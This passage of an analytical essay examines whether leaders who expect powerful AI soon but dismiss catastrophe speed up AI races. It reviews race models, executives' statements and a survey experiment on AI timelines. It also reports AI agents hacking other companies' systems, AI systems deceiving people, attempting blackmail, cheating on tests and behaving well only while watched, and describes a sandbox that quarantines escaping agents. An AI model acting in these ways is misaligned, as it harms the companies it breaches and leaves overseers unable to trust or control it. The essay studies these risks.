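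Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe won't restrain actors once a race is under way. The disaster would harm the leader and the follower alike, so the harm cancels out when an actor compares leading with following. A bigger potential disaster therefore doesn't delay deployment and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which actors deploy AI even though they expect the result to be bad on balance. Tan attributed the difference from the RAND result to timing, because RAND's countries choose before the race starts, whereas Tan's already assume that their rival is accelerating.

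If Tan is right, it hardly matters whether the leaders of AI projects expect AI soon without fearing it, because worried leaders race as well. But the argument holds only if the winner takes nearly everything and one side's restraint would not make a catastrophe less likely. The second condition is doubtful for a project that is well ahead, since its pause would delay the most dangerous system.

### How much safety teams give up

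Teams don't have to choose between rushing and waiting, because they can also take more or fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how many they would take in a race to build the first powerful AI. The model has four main quantities:

- the number of teams, *n*;
- each team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*;
- each team's level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), which is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster if it wins;
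- enmity, *e*, from 0 (teams don't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The larger *μ* is, the more the result depends on capability rather than on neglecting safety. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

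*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

(If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety.) With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases with *μ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
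|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a larger role for skill. Having fewer teams usually helps, but extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to skimp on safety.

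The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are. We can extend it to teams that underrate the danger, by supposing that each team believes the probability of disaster is only a fraction *k* of the true one. In the no-information case, balancing gain against loss as before gives

true chance of disaster = 1/*k* − *μ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 100%. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance is 50% when they judge the danger correctly. If they underrate it by a fifth (*k* = 0.8), it rises to 75%. If they underrate it by a third, they take no precautions at all and disaster is certain. Mistakes do so much damage here because they have two effects: shortcuts look less costly, and a win looks more likely to be a safe one worth having. Teams that thought the danger was twice its true size would take every precaution. Real organisations surely respond less sharply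 than this, but the extension shows how a moderate error about risk could matter more than the number of competitors.

### Does racing require confidence that AI is controllable?

Later models mostly support the idea that low fear favours racing, though they differ about how much fear would stop it. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control of it, or pause. What they do depends on *C*, the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with low uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give three ranges:

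- if *C* is below about 1.6, only a race is stable;
- between 1.6 and about 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable;
- above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Someone who expects AI soon and doesn't fear it would dispute the 15% risk. If a state puts the risk at 1% but still expects the same gain in speed from racing, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 38. The state would then join a pause only if losing control were at least about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good.

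In Roussel and colleagues' model, states also race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Confidence in the technology with little fear of it, which is close to the soon-and-safe view, is the combination most favourable to racing. However, the uncertainty variable also determines how much a sprint improves a state's chances, so the model can't separate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible from doubt about whether racing would win it. The model also doesn't include a date for superintelligence's arrival.

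*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), by the LessWrong user ikaxas, gives a simpler threshold. If your rival pauses, building alone is worthwhile only when the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, both sides prefer a mutual pause if they can trust each other. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing might value winning nearly as much as they fear doom, which would bring the threshold close to 50%.

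Companies can respond to danger in a similar way, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, and it would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, the firms might either race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, keeping pace is the only equilibrium. The firms care only about their own profits, so restraint doesn't require altruism, but they do have to recognise the risk. Firms that mistook a high risk for a low one would presumably race, even though keeping pace would serve them better.

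Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms have more trouble holding back when they can't see each other's capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safer when teams know less about their rivals. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that choose continually can slow down together and speed up if they see another firm cheating. If capabilities are hidden, a firm that cheats has time to build a lead before the others notice.

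Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing doesn't depend on how likely a state thinks it is to lose control of its AI. They grant the main assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of that advantage would give a nuclear-armed rival reason to attack the project before it finishes. And if the project succeeds, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own government. Both dangers remain even if the AI obeys perfectly, so a state that expects superintelligence soon and doesn't fear it going rogue could still have strong reasons not to race.

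They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10*q* is greater than 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or when *q* is above one in nine. With these values, even weak verification would be enough, but a state that values military dominance more highly would need better assurance.

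*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that speeds up to protect itself may create the threat it fears. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He thought that governments convinced enough to take the safety risks seriously would also realise that being months behind could mean staying behind permanently, which would make any arms-control deal unstable. His argument is the best reason to doubt that spreading fear would be enough to lower the danger, because a government that comes to believe AI is both powerful and dangerous has more reason to try to win the race as well as more reason to cooperate.

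### How expecting AI soon could make people safer

Most precautions make sense even to people who don't expect a catastrophe. Suppose a government could spend 3 now on securing its computer systems and retraining workers, and that this would prevent losses of 10 if transformative AI arrives within ten years. At a 20% chance of arrival, the programme saves 2 on average, which is less than it costs. At 80% it saves 8, so the government should fund it even if it thinks there is no risk of extinction.

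Some of these precautions appeal to competitors as much as to anyone else. A company that expects its next model to be very valuable has a strong reason to protect it from theft, which is one way a reckless group could get advanced AI. A company that expects hospitals and banks to rely on its systems within three years has reason to test them thoroughly, because a public failure would drive customers away. Someone who thinks rogue AI is science fiction can still expect criminals to use AI for fraud and hacking, and want controls on who can use it for what. Someone who expects AI to replace most office workers soon has reason to plan for unemployment now, since training schemes and benefit systems take years to change.

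People who deny that AI will be powerful have little reason to do any of this. The researchers in Field's survey who thought AGI was too distant to worry about could put off security and testing for the same reason, as well as research on catastrophe. If powerful AI arrives early, a society that never believed in it has no inspectors, no standards and nobody trained to respond. It may also have to make its first rules during an emergency.

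In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) based a national strategy on this kind of preparation. They argued that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter enemies' AI-enabled weapons, and prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. Their strategy involves neither winning an AI race nor slowing one down. The disasters they fear are mainly aggression and escalation between countries, which people can fear without thinking that AI itself will escape control.

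Karnofsky's argument supports this side too. The friend in the story had to accept that AI could be powerful before the danger could seem worth discussing, and *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* calls the idea that AI could be a huge deal, and soon, something of a prerequisite for helpful work. The soon-and-safe view might therefore be a stage that many people pass through before becoming concerned. Whether that is good overall depends on how many become concerned, how long it takes them, and what they build in the meantime.

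But preparing for ordinary harms covers only part of the catastrophic risk. Good security helps whatever a company believes about rogue AI, while the value of testing depends more on what the testers are looking for. A company worried only about embarrassing errors may stop looking when the errors stop, even if the AI has merely learned to avoid them when it is being watched. Karnofsky compares this problem to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping so well. Reassuring test results may also lead the company to develop AI faster. Since a company can prepare and race at the same time, its security budget doesn't show whether a company that expects AI soon and considers it safe makes the world safer.

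### What evidence would decide between them

The two arguments could both be right, because they partly concern different comparisons. The racing models mostly compare people who expect AI soon and dismiss the danger with people who expect it soon and fear it. The preparation argument compares the first group with people who think AI is far off. Expecting AI soon and dismissing the danger might therefore be worse than being worried but better than not paying attention. Karnofsky's story does challenge the preparation argument, because the friend was not paying attention before and became more dangerous after hearing half the message.

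Researchers could test that by following people with influence over AI as their timelines shorten. Karnofsky's fear would gain support if those who remained unworried moved money and staff into building AI faster, but did little more about security or testing than colleagues who still thought AI was distant. The preparation argument would gain support if they spent substantially more on precautions without also speeding up. Recording people's beliefs before they act would help, since having a job building AI may lead someone to believe it is safe. The behaviour of companies and governments also gives some evidence, but rarely allows such a clear comparison.

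Other observations would show how much beliefs about danger matter once a race has begun. Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters too small to threaten humanity, won't slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. If a serious accident frightened leaders into slowing down without any deal with their rivals, that would count against Tan's prediction. If they slowed only after each could verify what the other was doing, that would support the trust-dilemma account of Katzke and Futerman. If they kept racing despite good verification and a widely shared fear of catastrophe, changing people's minds about the danger would look much less useful, and changing the prize would look more useful. Tan suggests changing the prize by having the winner share the gains, and also suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

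Researchers could test part of this in a laboratory by adapting the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In that game, two players act as companies and repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices earn more in each round but raise the chance that the eventual winner suffers a setback. The experimenters set the maximum chance at one of three levels. In the adapted version, the setback would hit both players, and each would receive a different estimate of its probability. This would show whether one confident player is enough to make a worried one race.

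## What people who expect AI soon and reject catastrophe have done

Until somebody runs such experiments, the people who already build, fund and govern AI are a messier source of evidence. Assuming that whoever builds AI fastest thinks it is safe would be circular, because the question is whether people who think AI is safe build it faster. The assumption would also often be wrong, since several of the people building AI have described it as a threat to human survival.

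A stricter rule is to count someone as holding the soon-and-safe view only if their own dated statements show both beliefs. Enthusiasm about AI doesn't count as a timeline, and opposition to regulation doesn't count as an opinion about extinction. Although insincere statements would also satisfy this rule, only one of five well-known optimists meets it, and his timeline takes some interpreting.

### Jensen Huang

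Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, reported that in July 2026 he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", and that in September he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. The July remark is more useful because the September estimate covers only about four years. Someone who expected AI to arrive in 2035 and kill everybody could agree with that estimate.

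Jensen Huang's timeline is less clear. In March 2026 he said "I think we've achieved AGI" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). But he was responding to Fridman's definition of AGI, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang had in mind something like an app that a few billion people buy for 50 cents before the business fails, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that few AI researchers would accept that definition. The remark is therefore poor evidence that Huang thinks AI already matches people across most intellectual tasks.

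Other statements are better evidence. In the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), an interviewer asked whether AI was the next industrial revolution, and Huang answered yes. On Fridman's podcast he called the end of disease a reasonable thing to expect, and guessed that understanding the "biological machine" was about five years away. That is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, and it is soon. (Executives do call a lot of things industrial revolutions.)

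Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), though he told CBS News that they should go no faster than they should and that compromising safety "can't happen". He wants governments to regulate harms that are occurring and leave hypothetical ones alone, and compares AI with cars, which became safer as the technology improved. He thinks product liability and cybersecurity law already covers AI companies (Attack of the Fanboy, *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*). In January 2026 he argued that frightening people about AI scares away the investment that would make it safer (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*).

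Huang wants to sell chips to China, so he doesn't take the hard line on export controls that Karnofsky associates with the competition frame. In May 2025 he called American limits on chip sales to China a failure, and before a White House dinner with President Xi Jinping in September 2026 he said he wanted to discuss global standards for AI. Someone who thought the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to sell chips to a rival country. Selling them makes more sense for someone who thinks AI is an enormous but otherwise ordinary industry, and for someone with a commercial interest in chip sales, as Huang has.

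Nvidia also sells safety products. On 28 September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into other firms' systems, it released a platform for controlling agents. Hong described two components. One puts each agent in an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and passwords. The other runs outside that environment, on separate Nvidia processors, and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave. An Nvidia executive said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, earlier that year.

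This is roughly what the preparation argument predicts, since Huang calls extinction nonsense but is paying engineers to contain AI. A barrier like this is also useful whatever the agent's motives are, although it wouldn't stop an agent from doing damage with access somebody had given it. Huang doesn't need to believe in rogue superintelligence to want such a product, because customers who buy it need more Nvidia hardware.

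### Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, clearly expects superintelligence soon. In a July 2025 Meta letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. In an August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he expected people to be using it within "the next few years".

Zuckerberg doesn't seem to reject catastrophe, although he expresses surprise in the essay that so many AI developers talk about doom. He lists keeping humanity in control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta is working on, and people don't usually plan to prevent things they consider impossible. He seems to think that the danger is real and that somebody will deal with it.

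His plan for dealing with it is to give everyone superintelligence. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He says the same about hacking, where defenders with superintelligence could repair every system. He thinks trying to build a single benevolent superintelligence is a mistake because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others.

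That is a decent argument against letting one company or government control the technology. It is a much weaker answer to the risk of losing control of the AI itself, because it assumes that every lawyer works for its client. If a flaw in training gave the lawyers some other goal, distributing a billion of them would spread the flaw.

Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. He argued that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for harm their systems cause. But he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He supported independent evaluators, and said Meta had committed to putting most of its computing power into products for people rather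 than a race towards AI that improves itself. In the August essay, he proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of their models so it could find security holes before release.

Meta releases open models that anyone can run and modify, and it can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Zuckerberg also wants the US to build data centres and power plants faster, to stay ahead of China. He defends "distillation", in which a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one, although the US government accuses Chinese companies of using it to copy American AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who noted that Meta's own AI had recently hacked another company and asked how anyone at Meta expected to control something exponentially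 smarter.

### Optimists without a date

The investor Marc Andreessen is probably the best-known critic of predictions of AI doom. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) calls the fear that AI will decide to kill us a category error, and argues that companies should be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can. He considers AI at least as important as electricity. The essay shows that he rejects catastrophe, but it gives no date for human-level AI, so it doesn't show whether he expects that soon.

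Vice President JD Vance doesn't belong in this group either, for the same reason. Americans who hear "AI" think of Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Vance said in September 2026 that this is "just not gonna happen", according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*. But he gave no date for AGI and may not expect very much from it. He told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would never replace human beings, and he doesn't think robots will take everyone's job.

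Vance worries a good deal about AI without fearing extinction. In an interview described in a Romanian news report, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), he called the slow loss of privacy a much bigger concern than killer robots. He also feared surveillance and a widening gap between rich and poor. He considers hacking the most obvious harmful use of the best current models.

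President Donald Trump comes closer to fitting this group than Andreessen or Vance. He expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), which is almost the standard definition of transformative AI. He also posted that AI destroying humanity is a "HOAX", as Hong reported. These statements lack only a date. He probably doesn't expect all this to be as far off as 2060, since he ordered federal agencies to start calling AI "Super Intelligence" in 2026, but that is a guess about his timeline from his behaviour, which the rule is meant to prevent.

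### The White House in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run xAI and OpenAI, agreed. Trump answered the next day that unnamed "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He suspected the companies wanted protection from antitrust law, which stops competitors from acting as a cartel.

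On 29 September Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development at all, which rules out both a ban on superintelligence and the milder slowdown Amodei had asked for. Trump gave competition as his reason: "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot."

Later that day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology leaders, including Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Musk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train advanced models to set up four layers of control:

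1. monitoring of what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including on hacking and on biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks the monitoring;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The document is surprising from a president who calls the danger a hoax, but it supports the preparation argument less than it might seem to, because it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they will use. Zuckerberg had said two weeks earlier that independent evaluators were already standard practice at Meta, so at least part of it committed him to little that was new. Since Huang and Amodei both signed,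 a signature is almost no evidence of what the signer believes.

Beliefs about catastrophe probably matter more in Vance's argument for relying on existing law. He wants to try competition and product liability first, because they have worked before, and add rules later if they fail. This is sensible for harms that society can recover from, because a company that pays for one disaster has a reason to prevent the next. But nobody could sue or add rules after extinction, so the plan depends on Vance being right that it won't happen.

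### People who fear AI and build it anyway

Many people have rushed to build AI that they expected to make most of humanity irrelevant, or have done something similar, and their reasons are well documented. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone would do this.

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk in an email, later published in a lawsuit, that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Musk had already called AI our biggest existential threat. They and several others founded OpenAI in December.

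Altman has since given part of the credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for more than two decades that AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The post was partly a tease, and we can't know whether AI would have come later without Yudkowsky. If Altman is even half right, however, this is a worse result than the one in Karnofsky's story, because OpenAI's founders had heard the whole message, while Karnofsky's friend rushed off after hearing half of it.

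Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models. He incorporated xAI, which trains such models, the same month.

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one to two years away. He doesn't think it will inevitably turn on us, because the arguments for that conclusion are abstract and have hidden assumptions. But he thinks it could, because AI systems have already deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated in tests. He concludes that the risk is real and hard to remove, but that the odds are good if people act carefully. He also writes that AI produces much of Anthropic's code and is already speeding up work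 on the next generation of AI. Anthropic describes its work on AI as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, applied a similar argument to a whole country in *Situational Awareness* (2024), part of which Field used in the reading test. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that nobody yet knew how to control superintelligence. He still wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly because a large lead would give it time to be careful. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could spend six months making its AI safe and still finish first.

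The plan works only if the leader is willing to give up some of the lead. Trump's remark about "leading by a lot" suggests that he isn't, since he offered the lead as a reason not to slow down. Whether the person in charge rejects the risk does seem to matter here, because someone who fears AI may see a lead as time to slow down, while someone who thinks the fear is a hoax has no reason to use it that way.

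| | Huang | Zuckerberg | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "Complete nonsense" | A concern to manage | A real risk, with good odds of avoiding it |
| Industry-wide slowdown | Against | Against | For, since September 2026 |
| Government rules | Existing law is enough | Mostly self-regulation, with outside evaluators | Limited rules now, stronger ones if the evidence supports them |
| China | Wants to sell it chips | Wants the US to stay ahead, but defends distillation | Compared selling it advanced chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons |
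| Own business | Supplies AI developers | Builds frontier AI | Builds frontier AI |

The three build nearly the same things and differ most in what they want from governments and other companies. The man most worried about AI takes the hardest line on China.

### Does rejecting the risk drive the race?

Calm about catastrophic risk can't be the only thing driving the race to build AI. According to Arvinte, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all asked for stricter government oversight of AI, and between them they run most of the leading AI developers outside China. Meta, whose leader is calmer about the risk, has struggled to keep up with them, as Chan and Ortutay noted. If calm were what made people race, we would expect Meta to be ahead.

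These examples include only people who chose to build AI, though, so they can't show whether rejecting the risk makes people more likely to build it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 capable people who expect transformative AI soon, half fear it. If 40% of the unafraid and 10% of the fearful go to work on the most advanced AI, there will be 200 unafraid builders and 50 fearful ones. Rejecting the risk would then make people four times as likely to build AI, even though a fifth of the builders would be afraid of it. To measure the effect, we would also have to count the people who stayed away, and news reports don't cover them.

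Many of the people who run AI companies fear catastrophe. One likely reason is that, when these companies were starting, few people took AGI seriously enough to found a company to build it, and many of those who did had come across the idea in writing about its dangers. If so, expecting AI to be very powerful got them into the field, and fear mainly affected which project they joined or started. This fits the RAND model, in which even a worried country accelerates if it expects its rival to.

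In his October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit. Some already had. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI who takes the risk of extinction seriously, resigned in September and published a series of warnings. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, was still working on alignment at Anthropic.

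Whether worried employees lower the danger more by staying or by leaving depends largely on who would replace them. If a company can easily hire someone less worried, leaving removes a careful person without slowing the work. Leaving does slow the company, and hurts its credibility, if people with their skills are scarce. If many left, the people still building AI would be, on average, closer to the view that AI will arrive soon and won't be catastrophic. But safety staff who stay may help everyone else go faster, since a respected safety team makes a company look more trustworthy to customers and regulators.

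### Expecting a great change and preparing for it

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a different view from Huang. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, which many people consider the most likely route to superintelligence, but they don't assume it will lead there. One reason for their doubt is a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and those on open-ended tasks.

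They want to reform institutions to cope with AI, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They don't conclude that society can relax or that anyone should race. Huang thinks existing law will mostly be enough. Both expect AI to change a great deal, and neither treats an apocalypse as the likely result, but they want very different things from governments.

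Like Zuckerberg, they don't meet the rule. They doubt that superintelligence will follow, but that doesn't rule out catastrophe, and they wouldn't ask for better defences if they thought AI was harmless. Depending on how AI's arrival is defined, they may not expect it soon either. They are also academics with no chips to sell and no model that a rival might overtake, so they have very little to lose by urging preparation over speed.

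Their advice depends on having time to carry it out, because reforming a ministry or court system takes years. If AI became as good at open-ended work as it is at mathematics, the slow spread they expect might not last long enough for such reforms. Even then, resilience would help against criminals who use AI to attack hospitals or power grids, though probably much less against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

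### Why money and rivalry get in the way

Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Someone in Huang's position has an excellent reason to call AI safe whether or not he thinks so. Some invented numbers show how much this weakens his statements as evidence. Suppose we start with even odds that a chief executive privately rejects the risk. If he does, there is a 95% chance he says so in public. If he doesn't, there is still a 60% chance he says so, because fear is bad for sales. Hearing him reject the risk should then raise our estimate to

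(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61%

If the speaker had nothing to gain, and only 5% of people who feared AI would claim not to, the same statement would raise the probability that the speaker doesn't fear AI to 95%. Huang replies that he would lose from a disaster too, because Nvidia's value depends on people deploying AI safely. That's true, but it only gives him a reason to prevent disasters he already believes in.

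Each side has questioned the other's motives. Huang said that AI leaders who warn of doom while building AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and that companies asking for new rules may want to escape existing ones. Other critics called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving. All of them could be right. A slowdown would help a leading company keep its lead and hurt one that is trying to catch up. Amodei, whose company is among the leaders, wants a slowdown, while Zuckerberg, whose company is behind, doesn't. Their opinions about the danger would lead them to the same positions, so we can't tell from the positions whether self-interest or belief explains them.

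Even Anthropic's most official warning is ambiguous evidence of what the company believes. The prospectus for its planned share sale describes possible existential risks to humanity, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). But prospectuses list everything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over risks that a company failed to disclose, so even a lawyer who doubted these risks might have insisted on the warning.

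Rivalry with China also makes it harder to tell whether Trump's views on extinction explain the American government's refusal to slow down. After the White House meeting, Amodei repeated Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins and called it very important, then added that the technology "has very real risks". Trump calls the danger a hoax and Amodei has spent years warning about it, but they agree that winning is very important. If it is, rivalry alone could explain the refusal. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, put this rivalry at the centre of Trump's position.

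Decisions that cost money are better evidence than statements. OpenAI, whose leader supports pacing AI development, held back a model called Astra 6.1 in September because it had failed internal safety tests. Meta, whose leader opposes a coordinated slowdown, says it held back Muse for months. Both companies gave up sales while their rivals kept going, but they may also have wanted to avoid the lawsuits and bad publicity an unsafe model would have brought.

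## Experiments that vary how soon AI is said to arrive

Executives and politicians can gain or lose money or votes through what they say about AI, so it's hard to isolate the effect of a belief from their behaviour. An experiment can show this effect for small changes in belief, because researchers randomly assign which message each person reads.

Only one published experiment seems to have varied the arrival date while holding the rest of the message fixed. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, two political scientists, surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and published the results in The Journal of Politics. (Zhang also ran the 2018 survey of Americans with Allan Dafoe.)

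### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned respondents to four groups. Three groups read a short passage in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival date of this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group got no date.

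Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody), limits on automation, job retraining and more money for AI research.

The experiment drew on construal level theory, which holds that people picture distant events abstractly and near events concretely. A teacher who hears that AI will take over teaching in 2060 may think vaguely about technological change, while one who hears 2026 may think about the mortgage. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists distance in space, social connection and likelihood alongside distance in time. If a concrete picture makes people want protection, the 2026 group should have worried most and wanted the most from government.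 Self-interest predicts the same thing, since a teacher who was 50 in 2024 will be 86, and probably retired, in 2060.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy views. The three passages gave different dates but the same prediction about jobs, so the extra concern probably came from reading about AI replacing workers, regardless of the date.

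The survey's closest measure of support for faster AI development was support for more AI research funding, though respondents could also have favored that funding in the hope that it would make AI safer. Policy views barely changed, so there is no sign that being told AI would arrive soon made people want to speed it up.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the oddest result, that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. The result doesn't show that distant forecasts worry people more than near ones. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two of them had a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations. If the 2060 passage raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026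 passage by 0.10, only the 2060 effect would be statistically significant, yet the two effects would differ by just 0.03, which could easily be chance.

Groups of that size are also too small to detect small effects reliably. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two dates, and a much lower chance of detecting a difference half as large. It is therefore decent evidence against a large effect of these messages, but only weak evidence against a small one.

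### Did people believe the date?

Menon and Zhang asked people when they expected job losses, and the forecasts barely changed their answers. The null result on policy views could therefore mean that people don't care much about dates when they think about policy, or that they care but didn't believe these dates.

Some arithmetic shows how little the experiment can do to separate the two. If a message affects policy views only by changing the expected date, then

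effect of message on policy = effect of message on expected date × effect of expected date on policy

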